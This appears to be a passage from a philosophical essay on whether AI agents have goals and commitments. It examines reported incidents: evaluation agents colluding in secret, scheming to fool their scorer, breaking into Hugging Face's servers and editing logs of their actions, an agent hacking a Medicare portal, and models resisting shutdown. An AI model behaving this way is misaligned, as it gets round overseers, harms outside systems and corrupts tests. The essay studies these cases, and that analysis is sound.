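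Both traditions have trouble with instability. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a language model does, which makes it hard to say that the model pursues one goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. The second reply needs care, because if any answer can count as an attempt to please, the goal doesn't help an observer predict what the model will do.

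They also point out that users set an agent's goals, that many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and that training and several layers of instructions shape what an agent does. They conclude that its apparent goals may be a patchwork. The useless key is a small example, if the researchers are right that old associations from training were competing with the user's instructions. It seems less important that someone else set the goal, since people often adopt their employer's aims.

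### What the probe would leave out

If future researchers find a state in the network that represents reaching G as the thing to do, and changing that state reliably changes the agent's course, the finding would meet a representationalist's requirements for attributing the goal to the agent, but not Brandom's.

Ana's commitment to open her umbrella allows Ben to ask why she hasn't. The state in the network would explain why the agent usually heads for G. If the agent went for the key instead, the researchers could say the state had been too weak, but this would not show that the agent had broken a commitment or owed anyone a reason. Finding such a state might explain how a machine came to have the reliable disposition that acting on an intention requires. Brandom would still ask whether the agent treats "this move leads away from G" as a reason against the move, and whether others can properly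 hold it to doing so.

Brandom would also question where the state gets its content. The researchers trained the map probe on grids they had already labelled, so the map is correct or mistaken by the standard of those labels. Training a probe this way is a sensible way to find information in a network, but it doesn't show that the network itself can treat anything as a mistake.

Dung describes a further requirement that comes closer to Brandom's. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. Researchers might find evidence of this inside a network. But a system could meet Dung's condition without anyone else holding it to what it says.

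Haugeland would be more interested in what the agent does about a conflict. On the larger grids, the decoded map often puts G on the wrong square, although the correct grid is in the agent's instructions. If the map is the agent's belief, Haugeland would ask whether the agent notices the mismatch and tries to correct it. An internal error signal wouldn't satisfy him, because a thermostat also responds to a difference between two temperatures. The agent would have to insist on getting the grid right, and be prepared to give up its whole way of reading grids if the conflicts continued. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to what Haugeland meant by not giving a damn when it wrote that it should take more measurements of its blocks and then didn't take them.

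## The Hugging Face break-in: what the agents were said to want

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack software, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face's servers, which ended when the company shut them out on 13 July. Investigators had to infer what the agents wanted from a record of the break-in, whereas researchers who study an agent in a grid can remove a door and run the test again.

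Fortune (2026) reported that month that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass their test. Two longer reports, both published on 26 August, disagree about the motive. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents tried to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was more about learning how the scoring program worked so that the agents could trick it.

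### Answers they already had

The best evidence for the second view is that the agents did not need to steal answers. To pass an exercise, an agent had to submit a secret string of characters, which it was supposed to get by breaking into the target program. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the right string for any exercise. They held back from simply submitting it because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it and fail them.

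That belief was false, but it had the kind of history Dennett asks for. The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would make this check. Their only mistake was assuming that OpenAI had included it.

The agents' behavior before the attack also fits the interpretation that they wanted to understand the scorer. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on their message board went into projects for deceiving the scorer. Some agents arranged for the others to receive details about it after they themselves had submitted their work and would no longer be running. An interpreter who thought the agents wanted to understand the scorer would not have been surprised when they turned to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other attempts at the same exercises. They were pursuing the same aim by different means,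 as Dennett's mouse does when the trainer moves the bar.

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
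| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30 per cent. These figures only weakly support either view. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have received both of the top two labels, and a record of an earlier attempt could have served either purpose, since it might contain a solution and show how the scorer had responded. One agent that led the attack wrote that it "Could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", which is consistent with both motives.

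Wijk and colleagues say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels in detail. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twenty of the agents they were investigating ran on the same model. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear.

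The other agents, about 95 per cent, ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not question because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI also let the investigators publish only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that the attack "seemed" to have this motive, and that level of caution is about right.

### Other motives that fit

The agents already had the strings, which is evidence against theft only if the strings were what they hoped to steal. They might instead have wanted a worked example of the intended attack, which would have satisfied even the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues reply that many agents were already very confident that their exercise was impossible, which would mean that no such example could exist.

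OpenAI's figures support this reply. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved exercise was more than forty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. But an agent can be confident that something is impossible and still look for help. The leading agent quoted above added, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration."

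Perhaps the agents wanted to pass, and saw solutions and information about the scorer as two ways to do it. This explains most of the record, but not why some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for the rest. Some of these volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the string for their exercise and expected the scorer to fail them for it.

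Other agents may have joined because their peers were doing so. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this training carried over to improvised channels. Agents may therefore have treated requests on the board as instructions.

The attack could also have come from habit rather than a particular goal. OpenAI found that its models had increasingly learned during training to get around obstacles. One agent had to give a social media post a specified time, but the website had no setting for it. The agent gained full control of the computer, changed the time, and received a reward. After many episodes like that, an agent might probe anything within reach whenever it got stuck, much as Smith and colleagues' dog may whine out of habit.

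### What would tell them apart

These explanations predict different behaviour under conditions the incident didn't include. The table shows what each one predicts stuck agents would do if they had another chance to break into outside systems.

| Main motive | Offered either the scorer's code or the solutions | Told, truthfully, that any correct string will pass | Given no contact with other agents |
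|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking the scorer | Takes the code | Submits the string and stops | Still attacks |
| Getting a worked solution | Takes the solutions | Submits the string and stops | Still attacks |
| Gaining access to more systems | Takes whichever gives more access | Still attacks | Still attacks |
| Helping or following other agents | Takes what the others ask for | Stops once the others have passed | Leaves the systems alone |

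The habit is harder to classify. An agent with this habit would probe whenever something blocked it, even in work that nobody scores, and would stop probing when its ordinary tools were enough.

Two events in the record look like natural versions of such tests. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack. When the agents it sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as we would expect if it wanted access only as a way to pass. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. The whole attack also faded on 12 July after turning up little about the scorer, but a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know.

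OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This drop is important in practice, but those instructions could have weakened any of the motives in the table.

Before the August reports, METR had asked companies to record such incidents and investigate the worst of them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training had produced them. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the question about training, so nobody independent has checked OpenAI's account of the training.

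### Models that resisted shutdown

An earlier dispute shows how much changing the instructions can settle. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), from Palisade Research, reported that some models interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down before they had finished a task. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves, or just to finish the task.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined this in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025). They read the reasoning of one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main task. When they rewrote the instructions to make allowing the shutdown the top priority, the resistance disappeared, although a model that cared most about surviving should have resisted anyway.

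A Palisade researcher replied that the group had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and agreed with Nanda that a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour. But Palisade disputed the finding of zero resistance, saying the same wording had not eliminated resistance in its own experiments. It had also tried increasingly explicit prompts, the last of which said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often resisted anyway.

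A longer version of Palisade's work, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models' behavior differed greatly and also depended on how the shutdown instruction was worded. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers put standing instructions. If the models had only been unsure which instruction took priority, putting the shutdown instruction there should have made them more likely to obey, because system prompts normally outrank user messages.

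Other people in the discussion doubted that the original instructions were ambiguous. If someone asked you to take a maths quiz and told you to let anybody take your pen, you wouldn't normally hide it. A model might also see that staying switched on would help with many goals, but not consider this a good enough reason to disobey a clear order. Such a model would have behaved exactly as Gemini did. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is good evidence against an overriding desire to survive, at least in that model and setting, but it can't distinguish a weak desire from none.

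The Hugging Face agents are harder to excuse by pointing to ambiguous instructions, because they often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. Still, their instructions said that any unintended route would count as a failure. An agent could treat that as a scoring obstacle to get around rather than a prohibition. Researchers could test this by telling agents not to use unintended routes even if they would earn a pass. If the attacks stopped, much of the problem would lie in how the agents had understood the rules.

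### Anecdotes and missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, had warned about this kind of evidence, arguing that research on AI scheming relies too much on striking anecdotes and often lacks control conditions, as research on ape language did in the 1970s. In a famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and made the signs for "water" and "bird". Some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been remarking on the water and then on the bird. To decide, one would need to know how often she combined signs that made no sense together.

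Some of the criticism applies to the August reports. The most memorable quotations come from agents that GPT-5.6 Sol selected, and there was no control group of similar agents working on the same exercises without a message board. But Wijk and colleagues also searched all their transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, and OpenAI's comparison of solved and unsolved exercises serves as a rough control. That comparison makes it likely that impossible exercises drove agents to the board, but it is much weaker evidence of what they wanted once they were there.

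A deeper difficulty is that an observer has to infer a model's beliefs and goals together, as Smith and colleagues point out in their November 2025 paper on deception detectors. Many of the Hugging Face agents tried to alter records of their own actions. If they believed that only a scoring program would read those records, they were trying to pass, but if they believed that OpenAI's staff would read them, they may have been trying to hide the attack from people.

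Wijk and colleagues favour the first reading because, in the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering records was always about the scorer. This is good evidence if the agents weren't writing for an audience. One agent wondered whether its reasoning was recorded ("Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"), and a search of the transcripts found no agent trying to disguise its reasoning. But this evidence of candour comes from the same written reasoning. The first reading may still be right, because otherwise more than a thousand agents would have had to keep up the same pretence while writing openly about breaking the rules, which seems unlikely. Evidence that didn't depend on what the agents wrote would still be better.

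### "Please honor commit"

All of these motives are goals in Dennett's sense. Brandom would ask whether the agents held one another to commitments. Together, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of the messages use the vocabulary of commitment. Agents declared themselves the "owner" of a job, told others to "hold", and vetoed plans. Wijk and colleagues counted about 3,800 coordination messages by searching for words like these, but this doesn't show whether any agent treated another as bound.

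A few exchanges are better evidence. An agent called KAM1196A promised to try an experiment that would probably ruin its own exercise, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The message ended, "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against the experiment but that "continuity and fairness says go", and concluded, "We'll honor."

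One agent appears to have attributed a commitment and the other to have acknowledged it. The agents reacted differently to another volunteer, which announced a risky test and said it would report back, but was never heard from again. They concluded that the test had destroyed it and warned everyone not to repeat the test. People who keep score of each other's commitments make the same distinction, reproaching someone who is reluctant to keep a promise and excusing someone who can't.

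In another case, an agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to a teammate who had stopped answering. It asked, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and acted when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Acting when nobody objects resembles Brandom's idea that people are entitled to what they do until someone challenges them. A different agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person.

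But all this could also be coordination, in which each agent predicts what the others will do and writes whatever is likely to influence them. Language models learn from human writing, where appeals to honour and fairness often work. Nearly all these agents ran on the same model, so an argument that would sway the sender had a good chance of swaying the recipient. The message to KAM1196A also gave it ordinary reasons to agree, apart from its promise. Some agents also followed the rules only in form. One gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent.

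Wijk and colleagues don't describe any agent losing its standing because it had broken its word. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and kept observing it, but they report no penalty for the others. Another agent was angry when it found that someone had overwritten its work, and planned to restore the work and post a veto. Agents that set off false alarms apologised, which might mean that they accepted blame or were only correcting bad information.

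The published evidence therefore supports only the claim that, in a few exchanges, agents cited commitments as reasons and some of them changed their plans. Even if they were holding one another to account, that wouldn't settle who was accountable to Hugging Face. It might help to know what KAM1196A did next, but the investigators pieced together the plea to it from two fragments and never confirmed that it went through with the experiment. If it backed out, the most informative evidence would be whether the other agents accepted its next promise.

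## A chatbot asked to defend its own answer

Nobody knows whether KAM1196A kept its promise, because the investigators had only fragments of what it wrote. A chatbot's answers are easier to follow up because anyone who doubts one can challenge it and read the reply. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. He wanted to know whether its explanations are reasons in Brandom's sense, which would make Claude answerable for them, or only look like reasons.

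### Four commitments and two challenges

In November 2025 Muhammad asked Claude for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude set out arguments on both sides and recommended regulation. Muhammad kept score on the answer, as Ben does on Ana's claims, and listed four commitments:

1. Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
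2. AI companions can give "genuine comfort" and help people who are isolated or socially anxious.
3. They also carry real dangers, including dependency, social withdrawal, exploitation and loss of privacy.
4. A ban would be disproportionate, and governments should instead require age limits, transparency, safeguards and data protection.

Claude opposes a ban on grounds of freedom and comfort, and it treats the dangers as manageable through regulation. If new evidence undermined the claim about comfort, the case against a ban would be weaker.

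Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider the question using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Brandom holds that changing a word can change what a speaker is committed to. His example is "Boche", an old insult for Germans. Anyone who calls a man a Boche because he is German is committed to thinking him cruel.

Claude replied that the new terms strengthened the case for regulation but didn't fundamentally change its view of bans. It agreed that companies might exploit loneliness for profit, then pointed out that social media, gaming and dating apps raise similar worries and that governments regulate them.

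Muhammad finds a gap in the argument. If companies manipulate lonely people into using a product, those people may not be choosing it freely, so the appeal to freedom needs a defence. The comparison with social media doesn't provide one, because it doesn't explain why this kind of exploitation calls for regulation rather than a ban. That criticism is fair, but a speaker can reasonably keep her view when someone redescribes the facts in harsher words without adding evidence. Muhammad also never put this objection to Claude. On Brandom's account, speakers normally keep their entitlement to a claim until someone challenges it, so the gap would count against Claude only if Claude couldn't fill it when asked.

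In his other challenge, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions significantly increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. He asked whether this conflicted with the claim about comfort. Claude answered that such evidence would "directly contradict" the benefits it had described and weaken the assumption that users make informed choices. It mentioned drugs, unsafe medical devices and predatory financial products, which governments ban, and wrote that a ban on AI companions would become "more defensible" if the companions did similar harm. It also asked whether better design could reduce the harm and whether a ban would create a black market.

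Muhammad considers this a partial revision, because Claude's flat opposition to bans had become conditional. But Claude never wrote that its claim about comfort had been false. It wrote only about what would follow "if the data showed" serious harm. In Muhammad's view, Claude described how a rational speaker would change her mind but did not change its own. He thinks a person might have said that the appeal to comfort no longer held up and that, for now, a ban was hard to avoid.

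Muhammad had stipulated the finding, however, and had no studies to show. Someone who hears a stipulation can work out its consequences without believing it. Ana kept her claim about the bear because she didn't think Ben was entitled to his challenge, and Claude could have said the same of Muhammad's. Muhammad replies that he objects only to Claude's using caution to avoid the claim that would have defeated its own. But avoiding that claim is a failing only if Claude ought to have accepted it.

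The finding may not contradict the claim about comfort either. A drink can comfort a lonely man tonight, though drinking every night will damage his health. Muhammad interprets Claude as meaning that companions do at least some users good on balance, which could be true even if they harm users on average. Claude may therefore have conceded a contradiction that didn't exist, which would be as much a scorekeeping mistake as refusing to withdraw a claim.

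Muhammad admits that his test is narrow. He reports one conversation on one subject and includes no human answers to the same prompts. Because a language model's output is partly random, the same prompts might produce an outright retraction another time. The transcript shows that Claude can discuss a conflict among its claims without retracting any of them, but not how often it does so.

### Hedging in 225 essays

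Muhammad thinks Claude's hedging left its commitments unclear. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, looked for a similar problem in 225 argumentative texts: 75 each by human experts, other people and language models. The human texts predate November 2022, to exclude AI-assisted writing. The models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave a question drawn from one of the expert texts and asked for 1,500 words that took a clear position, acknowledged a counterargument and engaged honestly with uncertainty.

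Bakhshi distinguishes two kinds of hedge. Grounded hedges, such as "may" and "some studies suggest", limit a claim or tie it to evidence. Performed hedges sound uncertain but don't specify what the uncertainty depends on.

| Average | Experts | Other people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded hedges per 100 sentences | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed hedges per 100 sentences | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
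| Phrases with three parallel parts, per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Texts that left their question open | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Divergence score | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The divergence score is meant to measure how far a text's rhetoric exceeds its evidence:

divergence = (rhetorical devices per sentence × performed hedges per sentence) / (grounded hedges per sentence + 1).

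A text with no performed hedges gets a divergence score of zero, however much it exaggerates. One of Bakhshi's own examples of overclaiming begins "Without question" and calls the effects of sleep loss "nothing short of profound". It doesn't seem to contain a performed hedge, so it would score zero. The models used performed hedges twice as often as the experts did, which alone could account for nearly all of the difference between their divergence scores. The study is therefore better evidence of empty hedging than of overclaiming.

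Even the evidence of empty hedging is provisional. A language model labelled the texts, and Bakhshi did not systematically check its labels against human judgement. He thinks the instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty probably reduced the models' performed hedging, but the instruction might equally have increased it. The four models didn't differ significantly, though two contributed only 12 and 13 texts.

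The counts also depend only on wording. "Some studies suggest" qualifies as a grounded hedge even if no such studies exist, so checking whether a writer is entitled to a claim would require looking for the studies. Nobody challenged the models about their essays, so the counts can't show which claims the models would have defended or withdrawn.

### A broken commitment or none at all

Models do sometimes retract a claim outright. In an example from Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the model agrees, apologises and corrects itself. This is the kind of retraction Muhammad was looking for. Leighton still doesn't think the model has taken responsibility for its mistake, because it might name Sydney again in the next conversation.

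If Claude ought to have withdrawn its claim about comfort, it must have been committed to that claim, because someone who has claimed nothing has nothing to withdraw. When Ana stands in the rain with her umbrella closed, Ben concludes that she has failed to keep a commitment, not that she never had one. Brandom's eighteenth-century recruit was bound to serve even if he never acknowledged the obligation. Likewise, if Claude failed to do what a committed speaker should do, that failure can't by itself show that Claude had no commitment.

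Muhammad could say that he attributed the four commitments provisionally, to see whether treating Claude as a speaker would make sense of its replies. That is a reasonable method. Brandom agrees that people will stop crediting someone with the ability to make commitments if she almost never acts on them. But people would need to see many failures, and Muhammad has seen at most one.

Muhammad makes his better argument in reply to the objection that people hedge in the same way. Others can remind a person next week of what she said, and she can treat the correction as binding from then on. Muhammad says that nothing binds Claude in this way, and that readers supply whatever continuity there is between its answers. This argument doesn't depend on the transcript, because if nothing binds Claude, even a perfect retraction would only have been more text. If something does bind it, its hedging was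 at worst a lapse. To find out whether anything does, we would have to know what happens to Claude's claims after the conversation ends.

### In the game or imitating it

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, agrees with the article he discusses that language models only imitate speakers. People learn to speak among others who hold them answerable for what they say, whereas models learn which words tend to follow which, and Sambrotta thinks that later training on human feedback doesn't change this. In his view, models' behaviour conforms to the patterns of good reasoning, but they have no commitments or entitlements, so a model that retracts a claim is simulating a retraction. He calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of claims although nobody undertakes the commitment. He also rejects comparing models to small children who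 are partway to making assertions, because he thinks models respond to statistical norms and not, even in part, to the norms of reasoning.

Sambrotta relies on Brandom's argument that regular behaviour can't explain what makes behaviour correct. That argument applies to people too, since Ana's speech is also full of regularities, and it doesn't show that something whose behaviour is regular has no commitments. Sambrotta also needs the claim that a model can't treat anything as a mistake. He infers this mainly from how models learn, but a training objective doesn't determine what the trained system can do.

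For Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, the same training makes Brandom's theory a good description of language models. A model can go straight from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" because it has learned how people use the words, without a general premise about apples. This resembles what Brandom calls a material inference. They also compare human feedback to the sanctions in his account of commitment. People choose the better of two answers, and developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The training minimises

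−ln σ(r of the preferred answer − r of the rejected answer), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The training loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that these exchanges between people and models establish which answers are correct.

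That makes it hard to see how the people giving feedback could all be wrong. Arai and Tsugawa note that if the training texts called apples rainbow-coloured instead of red, a model would probably come to believe that they are. If enough people then preferred that answer, it would seem to be correct on this view. Brandom rejects such views, since the villagers who beat the man with the leaf were mistaken about him. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that what insiders follow as a norm may look like a mere disposition from outside, but this doesn't explain how all the insiders could be mistaken. They also leave open whether models use concepts as rational speakers do. Their account is more convincing about how a model's sentences relate to one another than about whether the model is committed to any of them.

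Leighton thinks the answer depends on what a theory is for. If the theory is meant to explain how people and models work together, models only have to respond to what people say, repair misunderstandings and correct errors. For example, if a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model can answer about that town instead. But a theory like the philosopher Paul Grice's requires speakers to intend their hearers to recognise their intentions, and Leighton thinks models have no such intentions.

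He is less willing to grant that models can be responsible. He says they are sensitive to norms but lack the self-awareness to recognise that norms bind them. His examples include the error that may return in a new conversation and the contradictory justifications that models give in different contexts without noticing any tension. But a person who forgets a promise overnight has still made it, so the returning error is better evidence about the model's memory than about its normative status. If the person forgot every promise every night, though, people would soon stop accepting their promises. The contradictions don't settle the matter either, since on Brandom's account a speaker can be committed to two incompatible claims.

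The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes an intermediate position, which a blogger's summary states in its title, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. According to the summary, Wolfendale compares a model's output to a rumour. No particular person need have meant a rumour, but people can interpret it, question it and trace it to what others have said. He accepts that models lack beliefs and intentions. He thinks models differ from people in that we can ask people for their reasons, and the exchange can change people's views.

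The comparison shows how a model's sentence could matter in Brandom's game even if the model had no commitments. Someone who repeats a rumour is answerable for it. Similarly, a user who tells a friend that AI companions comfort lonely people has made a claim, even if he got it from Claude. He may defend it by citing Claude if Claude is reliable on the subject, just as he may cite a thermometer. But Claude, unlike a rumour, can answer a challenge, which is why Muhammad's question is difficult.

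### A desire to play the chat game

Dennett's approach is to ask which beliefs and desires best predict what a chatbot will write. Frankish tried this by asking ChatGPT about the wedding of the novelist Balzac. It said that he married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that he wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that an admirer who wanted to see where he married should go there. Anyone who attributed to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted the gist of these replies.

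But we can't predict a system's behaviour from its beliefs alone, without also attributing desires to it. Frankish sees no grounds for saying that ChatGPT wants to inform or advise anyone, because an interpreter should attribute the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs. A chess computer has no needs either, but the simplest interpretation is that it wants to play chess. Frankish proposes that language models want only to play what he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative human speaker would. The replies should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, though a user can change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. On this view, models don't assert, warn or apologise, so Claude never claimed that AI companions give comfort and had nothing to withdraw.

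This explains both retraction examples. A cooperative speaker works out what would follow from a stipulated finding, and admits the mistake when corrected about Canberra. But a cooperative human speaker also maintains her commitments. The better a model plays the chat game, the more its text will resemble a committed speaker's, and the harder it will be to tell from a transcript whether the model has commitments or is only playing the game.

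Frankish attributes more desires to people than to chatbots because what people say fits with much of what they do besides talking. This reason carries less weight against language-model agents, which also act. An agent might write that a file is unsafe and then refuse to open it, although opening it would finish the task sooner. Wanting to produce a suitable reply would not explain the refusal, so an interpreter could reasonably attribute a further goal. The refusal still wouldn't show that the agent was answerable for what it wrote.

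### The following Wednesday

Suppose a tutoring chatbot tells a student on Monday that a proof is valid and advises her to use the same method in her homework. It saves notes on the conversation and can read them later. On Wednesday, in a new conversation, she shows it a gap in the proof. If the chatbot brought up its earlier answer without being reminded and withdrew both the answer and the advice, that would be some evidence of a lasting commitment. It would be better evidence if the chatbot also kept to its correction the following week, on a problem where the same mistake was easy to make.

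Researchers would need to check that the chatbot was responding to reasons and not just giving way. They could challenge some of its correct answers and some of its wrong ones, sometimes with a good argument and sometimes only by insisting. A committed speaker would give up an answer when given a good argument, but not when the challenger merely insisted.

They could also vary whose answer it was by having the notes say, in half the trials, that a different chatbot had approved the proof. The tutor should find the same gap either way, but it has something to take back only if the answer was its own. If it apologised no matter which chatbot the notes named, it would probably just be continuing the text in front of it.

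For Brandom, what the student does would also matter. She might stop relying on the tutor's judgement of proofs until the tutor had judged them better for a while, and the tutor might hold her to what she had said on Monday. If both happened regularly, Sambrotta could still call the tutor's part a simulation, but he would have to say what it lacked apart from a human upbringing.

It is also unclear what would have the commitment. Frankish lists three things "the model" might mean: the abstract type, such as GPT-4, a copy of it running on a server, or the short-lived activity of a single chat. A commitment that lasts until Wednesday can't belong to Monday's chat alone. If it belonged to the type, and the model told another student on the same day that the proof was invalid, the model would be committed to both claims and entitled to neither. The best candidate may be the tutor as this student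 knows it, meaning the model together with its notes on her.

Even that might change before Wednesday if the developer replaced the model and kept the notes. A doctor who takes over a practice can correct her predecessor's diagnosis, but she doesn't apologise for having made it. Whether the new model should write "I was wrong" or "your previous tutor was wrong" would depend partly on whether the student and the developer treated it as the same tutor.

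## An airline's chatbot and a government portal: who answers for what an AI system does

A student whose tutoring chatbot approved a bad proof can ask it to retract its approval. If the advice had cost her money, a retraction would be little help, and she would want compensation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal had to decide who should pay for bad advice from an airline's chatbot.

### The bereavement fare

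Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, which stated that the airline did not accept such requests after the journey.

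Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the refund six days after the conversation. Air Canada refused. When Moffatt later sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an airline representative admitted it contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

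Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, the argument would also have freed the airline from responsibility for what its telephone staff tell customers. Rivers understood this to mean, in his words and not the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called it "a remarkable submission".

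He ruled that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Rivers ordered the airline to compensate a customer for a careless statement, not to keep a promise, so his ruling doesn't imply that a company must honour whatever its chatbot offers.

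Small-claims rulings of this kind don't bind other courts, and a company may avoid liability if the user had good reason to doubt the output. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia considered ChatGPT output that falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and the journalist who received the output soon realised it was false. The court ruled that OpenAI had not defamed Walters, but it did not hold ChatGPT responsible instead.

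### A test file on the Medicare server

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

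OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the message until the next day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He began by apologising and said, "We should have handled our responsibilities better," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said the breach should not have happened, but much of his explanation concerned the delay in disclosing it. He testified that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits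 response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said OpenAI had not contacted ministers because his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to speak to technical staff.

Someone who attributes to the agent the goal of getting the data could predict that it would try a second website when the first blocked it, which would be useful for designing safeguards. But the committee also wanted to know why OpenAI had taken four weeks to send an email, and the agent's goals are irrelevant to that question.

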